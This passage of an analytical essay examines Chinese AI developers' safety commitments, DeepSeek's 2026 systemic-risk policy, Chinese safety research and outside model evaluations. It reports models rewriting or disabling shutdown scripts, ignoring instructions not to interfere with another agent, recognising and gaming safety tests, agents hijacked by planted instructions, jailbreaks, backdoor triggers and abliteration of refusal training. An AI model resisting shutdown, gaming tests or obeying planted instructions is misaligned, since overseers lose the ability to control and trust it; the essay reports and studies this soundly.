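The first row shows the most important difference. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to say in advance how much risk would be too much, to stop if they could not get below that level, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Chinese signatories agreed to set baselines, but did not commit to publishing them or to stopping. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth and wanted to show that it would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

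The testing clauses also differ. Clause II does not mention severe threats, although Singer writes that both groups promised to test for them. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal advice, without testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Clause VI comes closer by mentioning "uncontrollable elements" in agents, but it commits companies to research and does not require a test before release.

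The Chinese text covers open-source models more fully. Clause I includes a specific promise about them, and several signatories release such models, so the promise mattered to their own business.

Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two documents, and concluded that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. This is probably right, given the order of events and the organisers' earlier contact with Chinese companies, but it is an inference because the Chinese text does not mention Seoul. If so, the signatories adopted the parts on teams, testing and transparency, and left out the thresholds that would have forced them to give something up. The earlier model of a copier's incentives predicts the same choice, because a safety team has a modest running cost, while a promise to stop could force a company to give up a whole product.

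### From promises to practice

In July 2025, seven months after signing, signatories reported how they were implementing the commitments. That was quicker than the roughly nine months that companies signing in Seoul had given themselves to publish their frameworks. But a company can accurately report that it has a safety team and a testing procedure without disclosing what the tests found or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

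DeepSeek disclosed more that September, in a document explaining how its models work and how it trains them. The document was meant to protect users' "right to know and control", and it largely matches Clause V. Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, noted that the company published it while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. Chinese rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect the same month. DeepSeek may therefore have published the document more because of the regulators than because of the 2024 commitments.

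DeepSeek also published a safety evaluation of its R1 and V3 models in the journal *Nature*. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), no major AI company had previously put research on the risks of its own models through peer review. The paper appeared eight months after R1, so customers were using the model before they could read the evaluation. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek advised developers who build services on open-source models to adopt "comparable risk control measures". This left the safeguards to developers it did not control.

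DeepSeek reportedly also evaluated its models for frontier risks without making the evaluation public. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) attributes this to a South China Morning Post report that cited unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek was doing more safety work than outsiders could see, and a count of its publications would underestimate its safety level.

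None of this made up for the missing thresholds, and in July 2025 two organisations outside the companies tried to fill the gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. In the green zone, where a model has crossed neither line, the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer strengthens its safeguards and limits who can use the model. In the red zone it suspends development or deployment.

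A developer that follows the framework assesses a model's risk by asking where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model that can write malicious software is more dangerous if it has internet access and its user wants to attack someone.

The framework has since reached version 2.0. It gives Chinese developers a threshold system in their own language, which they can adopt without negotiating with a foreign competitor. But neither organisation can make a company use it, and a thief could ignore it as easily as any Western framework.

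Developers can apply such a framework by releasing a model in stages or keeping its weights private. These restrictions are hard to interpret as evidence of caution because companies also have commercial reasons for them. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025 and charged customers for access. To credit a restricted release to safety work, outsiders need to know whether the developer would have restricted it less if its safety tests had gone better.

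### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out its policy on systemic risk in a 12-page summary. In the opening passage, which appears in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's report *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek writes that a growing body of research indicates that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. It describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing that risk. DeepSeek gives research as a reason for taking the danger seriously, but the passage does not name any papers.

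The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

According to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek judges these risks by a model's abilities and tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. The company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. 凤凰网 reports in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) that DeepSeek tests what the model can do, what it is inclined to do and whether the safeguards work.

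In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available online. It uses the comparison to place the new model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses the model against red lines, reduces the risks and considers a phased release, and the ethics committee approves |
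| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The red-line analysis also finds a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the ethics committee approves |

A model that is mediocre overall can still reach L3 if it is exceptionally good at hacking, which is sensible because an attacker may need only one dangerous ability. DeepSeek also approves online services and downloadable weights separately, so it could offer a model through its website and withhold the weights. According to 凤凰网, if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

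Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without provider-side safeguards, since people who download it will not have them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without those safeguards and 12% with them. Testing only the online product would have made the downloadable model look much safer than it was.

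This test leaves the model's trained refusals in place, although a user could remove those too. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the result. No such test appears in press accounts of DeepSeek's policy.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who test a model in a separate part of the organisation from those who manage its release. That should protect the testers from pressure, but the committee includes people from the product team, who may want the release to go ahead.

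### What the policy leaves to judgement

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. Its experts must decide which open model is the strongest at manipulation, for example, how close a new model comes to it, and how large a safety margin is enough. Careful experts could disagree on all three. But the leading American companies' frameworks are also vague in places, so the vagueness they share with DeepSeek's does not add to the safety deficit.

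The tiers also have a weakness that better judgement would not fix, because they depend on which models have already been released. Suppose, with invented scores for hacking ability, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading closed model 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek releases it, the strongest open-weight model scores 70, so a later model that scores 69 is in L1 and can be released under the ordinary procedure. A reckless competitor could have the same effect by releasing a strong open-weight model first. If models become seriously dangerous at a score of 65, the later model would be dangerous but would not need the committee's approval, and the ordinary safety assessment would have to catch the danger.

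DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model protects almost nobody if a stronger one is already free to download. This is fair if the new model is weaker in every respect, but less convincing if it is cheaper to run or refuses less often, since more people could then misuse it.

The upper boundary also moves, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones that are available to users. If Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't release a dangerous model, the boundary stays low and a DeepSeek model reaches L3 sooner. An originator's caution would then make a fast follower more cautious too, even if the originator published nothing about its safety methods.

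The reported conditions also cover release much more than training or internal use. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents with models it had not released. A developer that examined its models only just before release could miss such an incident.

### Borrowing and resemblance

There is direct evidence for one case of borrowing. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework. This fits the mechanism the optimist describes, in which a developer uses part of a published safety framework it had no part in writing, although this framework came from within China and DeepSeek had a working relationship with one of its authors. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the Yicai reports do not mention the reference, so the evidence for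 it is weaker than for the tiers.

DeepSeek's policy also closely resembles European rules. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, from July 2025, singles out four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. DeepSeek lists the same risks, except for radiological and nuclear harm. The code, too, covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, uses safety margins and asks developers to publish a summary of their framework. So much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek may have used the code directly, perhaps with European customers and regulators in mind, or may have picked up its categories through Concordia's work. Press accounts of the policy don't mention DeepSeek crediting the code.

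The resemblance to American frameworks is looser. Anthropic also sorts models into levels with stricter rules at each step, and OpenAI also has an internal group that reviews safeguards before release. But any organisation that manages a serious risk might adopt tiers and a review committee on its own, as hospitals and nuclear operators did long ago, so these features are weak evidence that DeepSeek copied anyone.

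Recent announcements from American companies are an even less likely source of DeepSeek's policy. 刘 groups the policy with OpenAI's 18 November account of its risk management, a 30 November proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to limit how fast AI improves itself, and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. But DeepSeek published its policy only three days after the latest of these, and a company would probably need longer than that to agree on three tiers and set up a committee.

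The Chinese commitments of 2024 could be why DeepSeek treats downloadable weights separately, since they include a promise on open-source safety and the numbered Seoul commitments do not.

### The state's part

The ethics committee also has a domestic precedent. China's general rules on ethics in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee of at least seven people, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and officers, so it was more likely modelled on them than on anything in California. The rules also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek reportedly brings outsiders in only when necessary. In April 2026 the government added ethics-review measures specifically for AI.

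Chinese regulators have given companies other reasons to act. Singer points out that the industry alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed the 2024 commitments could reasonably expect some of them to become compulsory, and could save itself trouble by starting early.

A national standards committee for cybersecurity writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which offers guidance on a wide range of risks and is now at version 3.0. When the committee issued version 2.0 in September 2025, it warned that open-sourcing a model can pass its weaknesses on to every product built with it. Tech360.tv reported this warning alongside DeepSeek's advice to developers. The framework is not a law, but a Chinese company has good reason to take it seriously because the committee is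 associated with the country's internet regulator.

State pressure makes the offset harder to estimate. If DeepSeek set up its committee because of Chinese rules, and would have done so without any published safety research, the benefit belongs in S_0. But a company may also need both a rule and a published method before it acts. In the earlier example, a company needed a benefit above 65 to develop a safety measure alone and above 35 to adopt a published version. Suppose a company would gain only 20 from the measure, and a new rule adds another 20 by making it risky to go without. With a total benefit of 40, the company would adopt a published version but wouldn't develop the measure itself. Without the rule, it wouldn't adopt even the published version.

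The Chinese evidence fits this combined explanation better than the idea that companies adopt safety work simply because it is free. Western frameworks had been available since 2023, when Anthropic published its first. DeepSeek published its policy three years later, after Chinese and European authorities had shown interest in the subject. Among copiers, published frameworks will therefore probably improve safety more at a company that a government can pressure than in a criminal group.

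The state can also make safety work less visible. Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A company might therefore test its models thoroughly but publish almost nothing.

### Voluntary, late and hard to check

A sceptic can make a strong case against giving these documents much weight. The 2024 commitments carry no penalties, and their vaguest terms, such as "realistic" baselines, are in the clause that matters most. DeepSeek took two years to publish a detailed policy on the open-source precautions it had promised. The company will not show outsiders its full analysis behind the release of an L3 model. As 刘 observes, nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

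The best reply to the charge of delay is that signatories reported on implementation within seven months, which suggests that they did not sign only for publicity. DeepSeek also published a training disclosure and a peer-reviewed evaluation during its two years. The reply is weaker on substance, because early reports about teams and procedures can show that a company has begun to organise safety work, but signatories took much longer to publish anything on the thresholds that would stop a dangerous release.

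Like the Chinese commitments, the originators' frameworks are voluntary, and some originators have since weakened their promises to pause. By late 2026 DeepSeek had a written condition for withholding its most capable weights. Together, these changes narrowed the gap between the two groups' written commitments.

The sceptic has the better case on verification, although DeepSeek has made two concessions. It let Concordia AI design, run and interpret the November assessment for a fee agreed beforehand, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings. This is better than self-assessment, even though DeepSeek chose and paid Concordia, which had also helped write the red lines the policy refers to. DeepSeek has also promised that future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Anyone will be able to check whether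 the next card does so, but it will be much harder to find out whether the committee ever refuses a release, because the public may never learn of a model that DeepSeek withholds.

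## Safety research produced in China

DeepSeek cited a growing body of research as its reason for taking systemic risk seriously, and Chinese institutions now produce a good deal of that research. Chinese developers could use it to make up for safety work they haven't done. But most of the researchers work at universities, so the number of papers is a better guide to what China's scientists can do than to what its developers do.

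### Counting the papers

The most useful counts come from Concordia AI, which assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It published *The State of AI Safety in China* in May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the main figures from the July 2026 edition.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
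| Half-year to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

China's output of AI safety research in April 2026 was almost four times the average of two years earlier. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* about a two-week visit in July 2026, host Nathan Labenz compares this output with 50 to a few hundred papers a month in the English-speaking world, a rough guess he got by asking AI models.

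In 2024 Concordia counted safety papers and preprints on frontier models to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It defined frontier models as large general-purpose models or AI built for scientific research. It left out military AI and most security work, such as protecting a model's weights from hackers. It also left out many safety papers on smaller models to keep the dataset clearly defined.

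The figures from different editions are only roughly comparable. A single month can be unusually busy, for example just after a conference deadline, while an average smooths this out. EconoTimes gives the 2026 figures without the rules behind them. Even under the same rules, more papers could qualify over time, because Concordia's 2024 examples of frontier models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which much smaller models have since overtaken. These problems make "nearly four times" imprecise, but the growth is too large for them to explain all of it.

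The number of research groups is even harder to compare. Concordia looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers, and called a group "key" if one of them had at least three frontier safety papers. The number of key groups fell from 13 on its previous list to 11 in 2024, even though output more than doubled, because Concordia had raised the threshold. The 2026 edition lists 28. If the threshold is still three papers, some groups will have met it simply because everyone is publishing more.

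Alignment was the most popular subject in 2024. Some researchers studied whether a model's values hold across languages, and others tried to align several AI agents at once. A smaller number tested for dangerous abilities. Interpretability papers were rare, partly because Concordia didn't count work on small models, which interpretability researchers often studied. By 2026, Labenz found more interpretability work, along with papers on deception and on models that behave better when they detect a test.

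Chinese researchers also test for things that Western researchers usually don't. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, checks whether a model respects Chinese values such as harmony. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Concordia's rules exclude some of this work, but a paper about "alignment" may still have little to do with catastrophic risk.

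### Who does the research

Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that wrote a risk framework with Concordia, co-authored about one paper in ten. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and that safety is not its stated focus.

Companies contribute less, and some of their research is Chinese only in a loose sense. The company groups Concordia named in 2024 belonged to ByteDance and Microsoft. Microsoft is American, and Concordia left ByteDance's research arm off its map of Chinese groups because the people doing the relevant work were in the United States.

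The Future of Life Institute counted four safety papers from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, which supports the same conclusion. The institute used different criteria from Concordia and would have missed work that a company's staff published under a university's name, but four papers in more than three years is still very few compared with 57 in a month.

This split matters because a university can publish a method that no developer uses. When Anthropic publishes a way of auditing models, it can require its staff to use the method on its own models. A professor at Tsinghua University needs somebody at a company to read the paper, find time to try the method and persuade a manager to pay for it.

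The division is less sharp because universities and developers also write papers together. About 60% of AI papers on all topics involve more than one institution, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team, for instance, planted hidden triggers in AI agents and could often make them misbehave while shopping online or using software tools. After such a project, a developer has staff who understand the attack, but may not have changed any of its products.

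### Four pieces of research

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), from Fudan University, is an early Chinese paper on loss of control. OpenAI and Google had tested whether their own models could copy themselves and reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team followed their approach with two weaker open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team gave each model software for running commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and checked whether a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

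The experiment measured whether the models could copy themselves when instructed to, not whether they would try without being told. It is a good example of published safety work being useful to outsiders, because the team used a test that originators had described and found a risk the originators had not reported. But the team were academics, and the paper does not show that Alibaba changed Qwen in response.

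ByteDance's best-known safety research is on unlearning, which means removing a behaviour from a model after training. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), the company's researchers reversed the usual training step on examples of harmful answers, so that the model became less likely to produce them. They also penalised it for drifting from its original answers to ordinary questions. In their comparison, this reduced harm more than RLHF did and took about 2% of the computing time. However, a model trained only on what to avoid may answer a dangerous question with nonsense instead of a sensible refusal. The method would still appeal to a copier trying to save money, although the researchers used small models.

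CAICT's tests of coding models, published in November 2025, are more directly about products. CAICT examined 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for mistakes, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malicious software. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

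At about the same time, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached a more reassuring result with *PACEbench*. They thought existing hacking tests were too easy, so they built networks of several machines, did not tell the models which ones were vulnerable, and added real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple attacks but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past the firewalls.

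The two results are compatible, because a model can help a novice write an attack without being able to carry one out alone. But in August 2026 Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software. A developer that relied on the reassuring PACEbench result, without rerunning the test on its new model, would have been using evidence that had quickly gone out of date.

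### Institutions and money

China has no single public body that does what the British AI Security Institute does. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

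The association doesn't test models itself. Several members do, but Singer and colleagues found that the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded in 2025 that the association was not yet set up to do significant research of its own. That July, the association reissued the 2024 industry commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The association probably helps more by giving influence to scientists who worry about catastrophe. CAICT gives loss of control only medium-low priority because it considers the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

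In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub that will host foreign researchers and send students abroad. Speakers at the launch named two Western hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, as models for it. Labenz believed that the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university, and guessed that it was philanthropic.

Large-scale philanthropy for AI safety seems unusual in China. In the United States, wealthy donors paid for much early AI safety research at nonprofits. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. EconoTimes found no figures showing how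 much independent groups receive. Charitable donations for all scientific research came to 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, but the published data do not separate out AI safety.

Z.ai has promised far more money than donors are likely to give. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, Tang Jie, a co-founder, said the company planned to commit resources "on the order of ten billion" to interpretability research. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) takes this to mean yuan, or about $1.5 billion, which would be roughly two-thirds of all 2023 donations for scientific research.

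The spending is only planned, and Z.ai has broken safety promises before. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but an accountability tracker found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that it had acted in any of the five areas they cover. Tang's letter also had a financial purpose. It came after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares and during a share sale that raised around $4 billion, so he had reason to justify expensive research to investors. But the sale also means Z.ai can afford far more safety work than it could in 2024.

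### From papers to products

An optimist can read all this as evidence that published safety work is likely to be taken up. Chinese researchers follow the Western literature. At the Tsinghua launch, they credited earlier work by putting the logos of Apollo Research, METR and the British AI Security Institute on their slides. Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology firm that has an AI agent read American discussions of AI safety and report on them every day. Tang's letter uses the term "superalignment", which OpenAI popularised for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

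Knowledge also travels from China to the West. American researchers extended Peking University's Safe RLHF, and Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, used a Chinese open-weight model in its own work on self-replication. In 2024 employees of Ant Group wrote most of an international standard for testing the security of language models. But the exchange is uneven, and Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch.

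Chinese safety research that resembles American work may have been developed independently. At an event in Shanghai in July 2026, Labenz saw Chinese researchers present a way to confine a model's hazardous knowledge to parts that a developer could switch off. It closely resembled a method that the American company AE Studio had developed with Anthropic, but he thought the Chinese team had developed theirs independently. If he was right, the American paper deserves no credit for any safety the Chinese method brings to a Chinese developer that works with the team. However, an earlier version of the American idea had been public since 2024, so the team may well have known of it.

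A sceptic would answer that paper counts mostly measure what universities reward. Academics need publications to get and keep jobs, and papers on popular subjects are easier to publish. Caixin's report found that AI research in mainland China is more concentrated on fashionable topics than in America. Labenz, who admires the Chinese researchers, describes them as being on conventional career paths. A rise from 15 papers a month to 57 could therefore mean that safety has become a fashionable research topic, while developers work much as before.

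The sceptic is right that the counts are weak evidence about deployment. Robustness to prompt attacks was already a strength of Chinese research in 2024, yet the coding models CAICT tested in late 2025 resisted fewer than 40% of advanced attacks. CAICT tested no Western models alongside them, so its results can't show how large the safety deficit was.

But safety research done because it is fashionable can still build ability. A student who writes a safety paper to get a degree learns how to run the experiments, and may later take a job at Alibaba or DeepSeek. By Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, those skills matter more to a company than free access to the paper. The research is therefore good evidence for the optimist's second premise, that a well-staffed Chinese fast follower could apply published safety work, but weak evidence for the third, that the company will choose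 to. It is hardly evidence for either premise when the follower is a group of thieves without such recruits.

Better evidence would connect specific research to a specific product. Employment records could show whether people who write safety papers work on a developer's main models or in a separate research team. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, and knowing whether its staff can delay a release would help. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers, which would be hard to fake and would show that the promised money was being spent.

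A developer could also use the report that accompanies a model to name the safety methods it used and give results from before and after applying them. Alibaba has done this for its small experimental models. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai disclosed that its online service uses a classifier and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and that the downloadable version would have to rely on safety training alone. Z.ai also planned to withhold the weights until it had finished its safety tests.

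Researchers have published a technique called abliteration that defeats refusal training and takes little computing power. It finds the signals inside a model associated with refusing and suppresses them, without any retraining. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people do with public weights, but it did not say whether it would test the model after this kind of tampering. If its next model report includes such a test and describes what the company changed as a result, outsiders will be able to trace a safeguard to a published paper.

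## Whether safety at fast followers has kept pace with capability

Outsiders can seldom trace a safeguard to a published method, partly because most Chinese models have no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models (1.1%) had results by launch, and it found no safety disclosure for 813.

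### Published test results

The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results, for example on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, that it could match to a particular version of a model. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports both these rules and the delays. Results for sixteen models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. A six-week delay matters when a developer releases weights, because anyone who downloaded the model on the first day can keep it whatever the tests show.

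The nine results published on time covered little of what worries people about frontier models. Four dealt with the model's behaviour and three with cyberattacks or biology, so only three of 857 releases came with a published test of the dangers Anthropic emphasised when it complained about distillation. Reasoning models, which are improving fastest, did almost as badly, with no published results for 93% of them.

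These figures measure disclosure, and a developer may test every model and publish nothing. DeepSeek reportedly kept its own evaluation of frontier risks private. Tests by outsiders can be just as hard to use. In 2025 CAICT, a state think tank, rated 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. Customers therefore can't tell which of these models it rated high risk.

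The total of 857 is also a poor base for a percentage. It averages about 95 releases per company in less than six years, so most must be small models, specialised models or minor updates, which an originator might not test for biological dangers either. Because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, its 3.6% can't show a safety deficit without a similar count for American developers. Comparing only flagship models would be fairer, and would probably still show a large gap, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind routinely publish a system card with a new flagship.

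A running total is also slow to reflect change. If, hypothetically, the nine companies released 30 more models and published results for every one, the share would rise only from 3.6% to 6.9%.

Some change seems to have begun. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists recent steps by five of the nine developers. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is the most interesting of the three steps because hacking draws on the same skills as programming, which customers pay for. If Moonshot made the model less useful to make it safer, it made the kind of sacrifice that a fast follower has most reason to avoid. But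 Thorbecke does not report how much ability the model lost or whether paying customers noticed.

Thorbecke also describes the 3.6% as models "accompanied by a published safety report". This wording makes the earlier record look better than it was, because more than half of those results came out after the model was released.

### What government testers found

Outsiders can learn more by testing the models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations,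 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When software searched for new attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American models.

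GLM-5.2 did worse when the danger was less obvious. It never refused in ten tasks to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, although the tasks could run for up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI's two assessments tested different companies' models in different ways, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Within the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might use online, but ran the American models with their providers' safeguards switched on. This comparison is appropriate for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's online service. It is also of little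 use for judging what would happen if someone stole an American model, since the thief would not get those safeguards and some of the American advantage would disappear.

CAISI may also have underestimated the danger from downloaded models, because it attacked them only with prompts and left their trained refusals in place.

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, it quoted the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This political setting is another reason to look for confirmation from an evaluator with a different sponsor.

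### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the shutdown tests

Some confirmation came from an assessment that DeepSeek itself commissioned. In November 2026 Concordia AI published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of the model. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without added guardrails. Concordia compared the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the April version of V4 Pro.

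Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since April. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to V4 Pro, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The most striking result was that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia designed these cases to test whether the model would resist shutdown, so 40% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Concordia also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods, so it seems to have had little ability to do anything more dangerous after interfering with its shutdown.

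V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas, so it would probably fall into the lowest tier of DeepSeek's December policy, where weights need only pass the ordinary safety assessment. Tiers based on capability can miss a fairly weak model that behaves badly, unless the ordinary assessment catches it.

A group with no financial link to DeepSeek found similar behaviour in another of its models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This figure is close to Concordia's 40%, but probably by coincidence, since the models and tests differed. The more informative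 result is that two groups with different funding both saw DeepSeek models resist shutdown.

When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Anyone who runs the model, or a similar one obtained by copying, can read about this result and add such a sentence to the model's instructions with almost no effort. But instructions did not always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

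Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently on the benchmark for resisting shutdown, and advised interpreting the result with caution. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and do something it would not do in a real situation. The true rate of interference could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

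Test recognition also makes comparisons over time unreliable. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. V4 Pro's improvement between April and August may be real, but some of it could come from the model getting better at recognising tests. Concordia audited its logs for this problem, which makes the results more trustworthy than benchmark scores alone.

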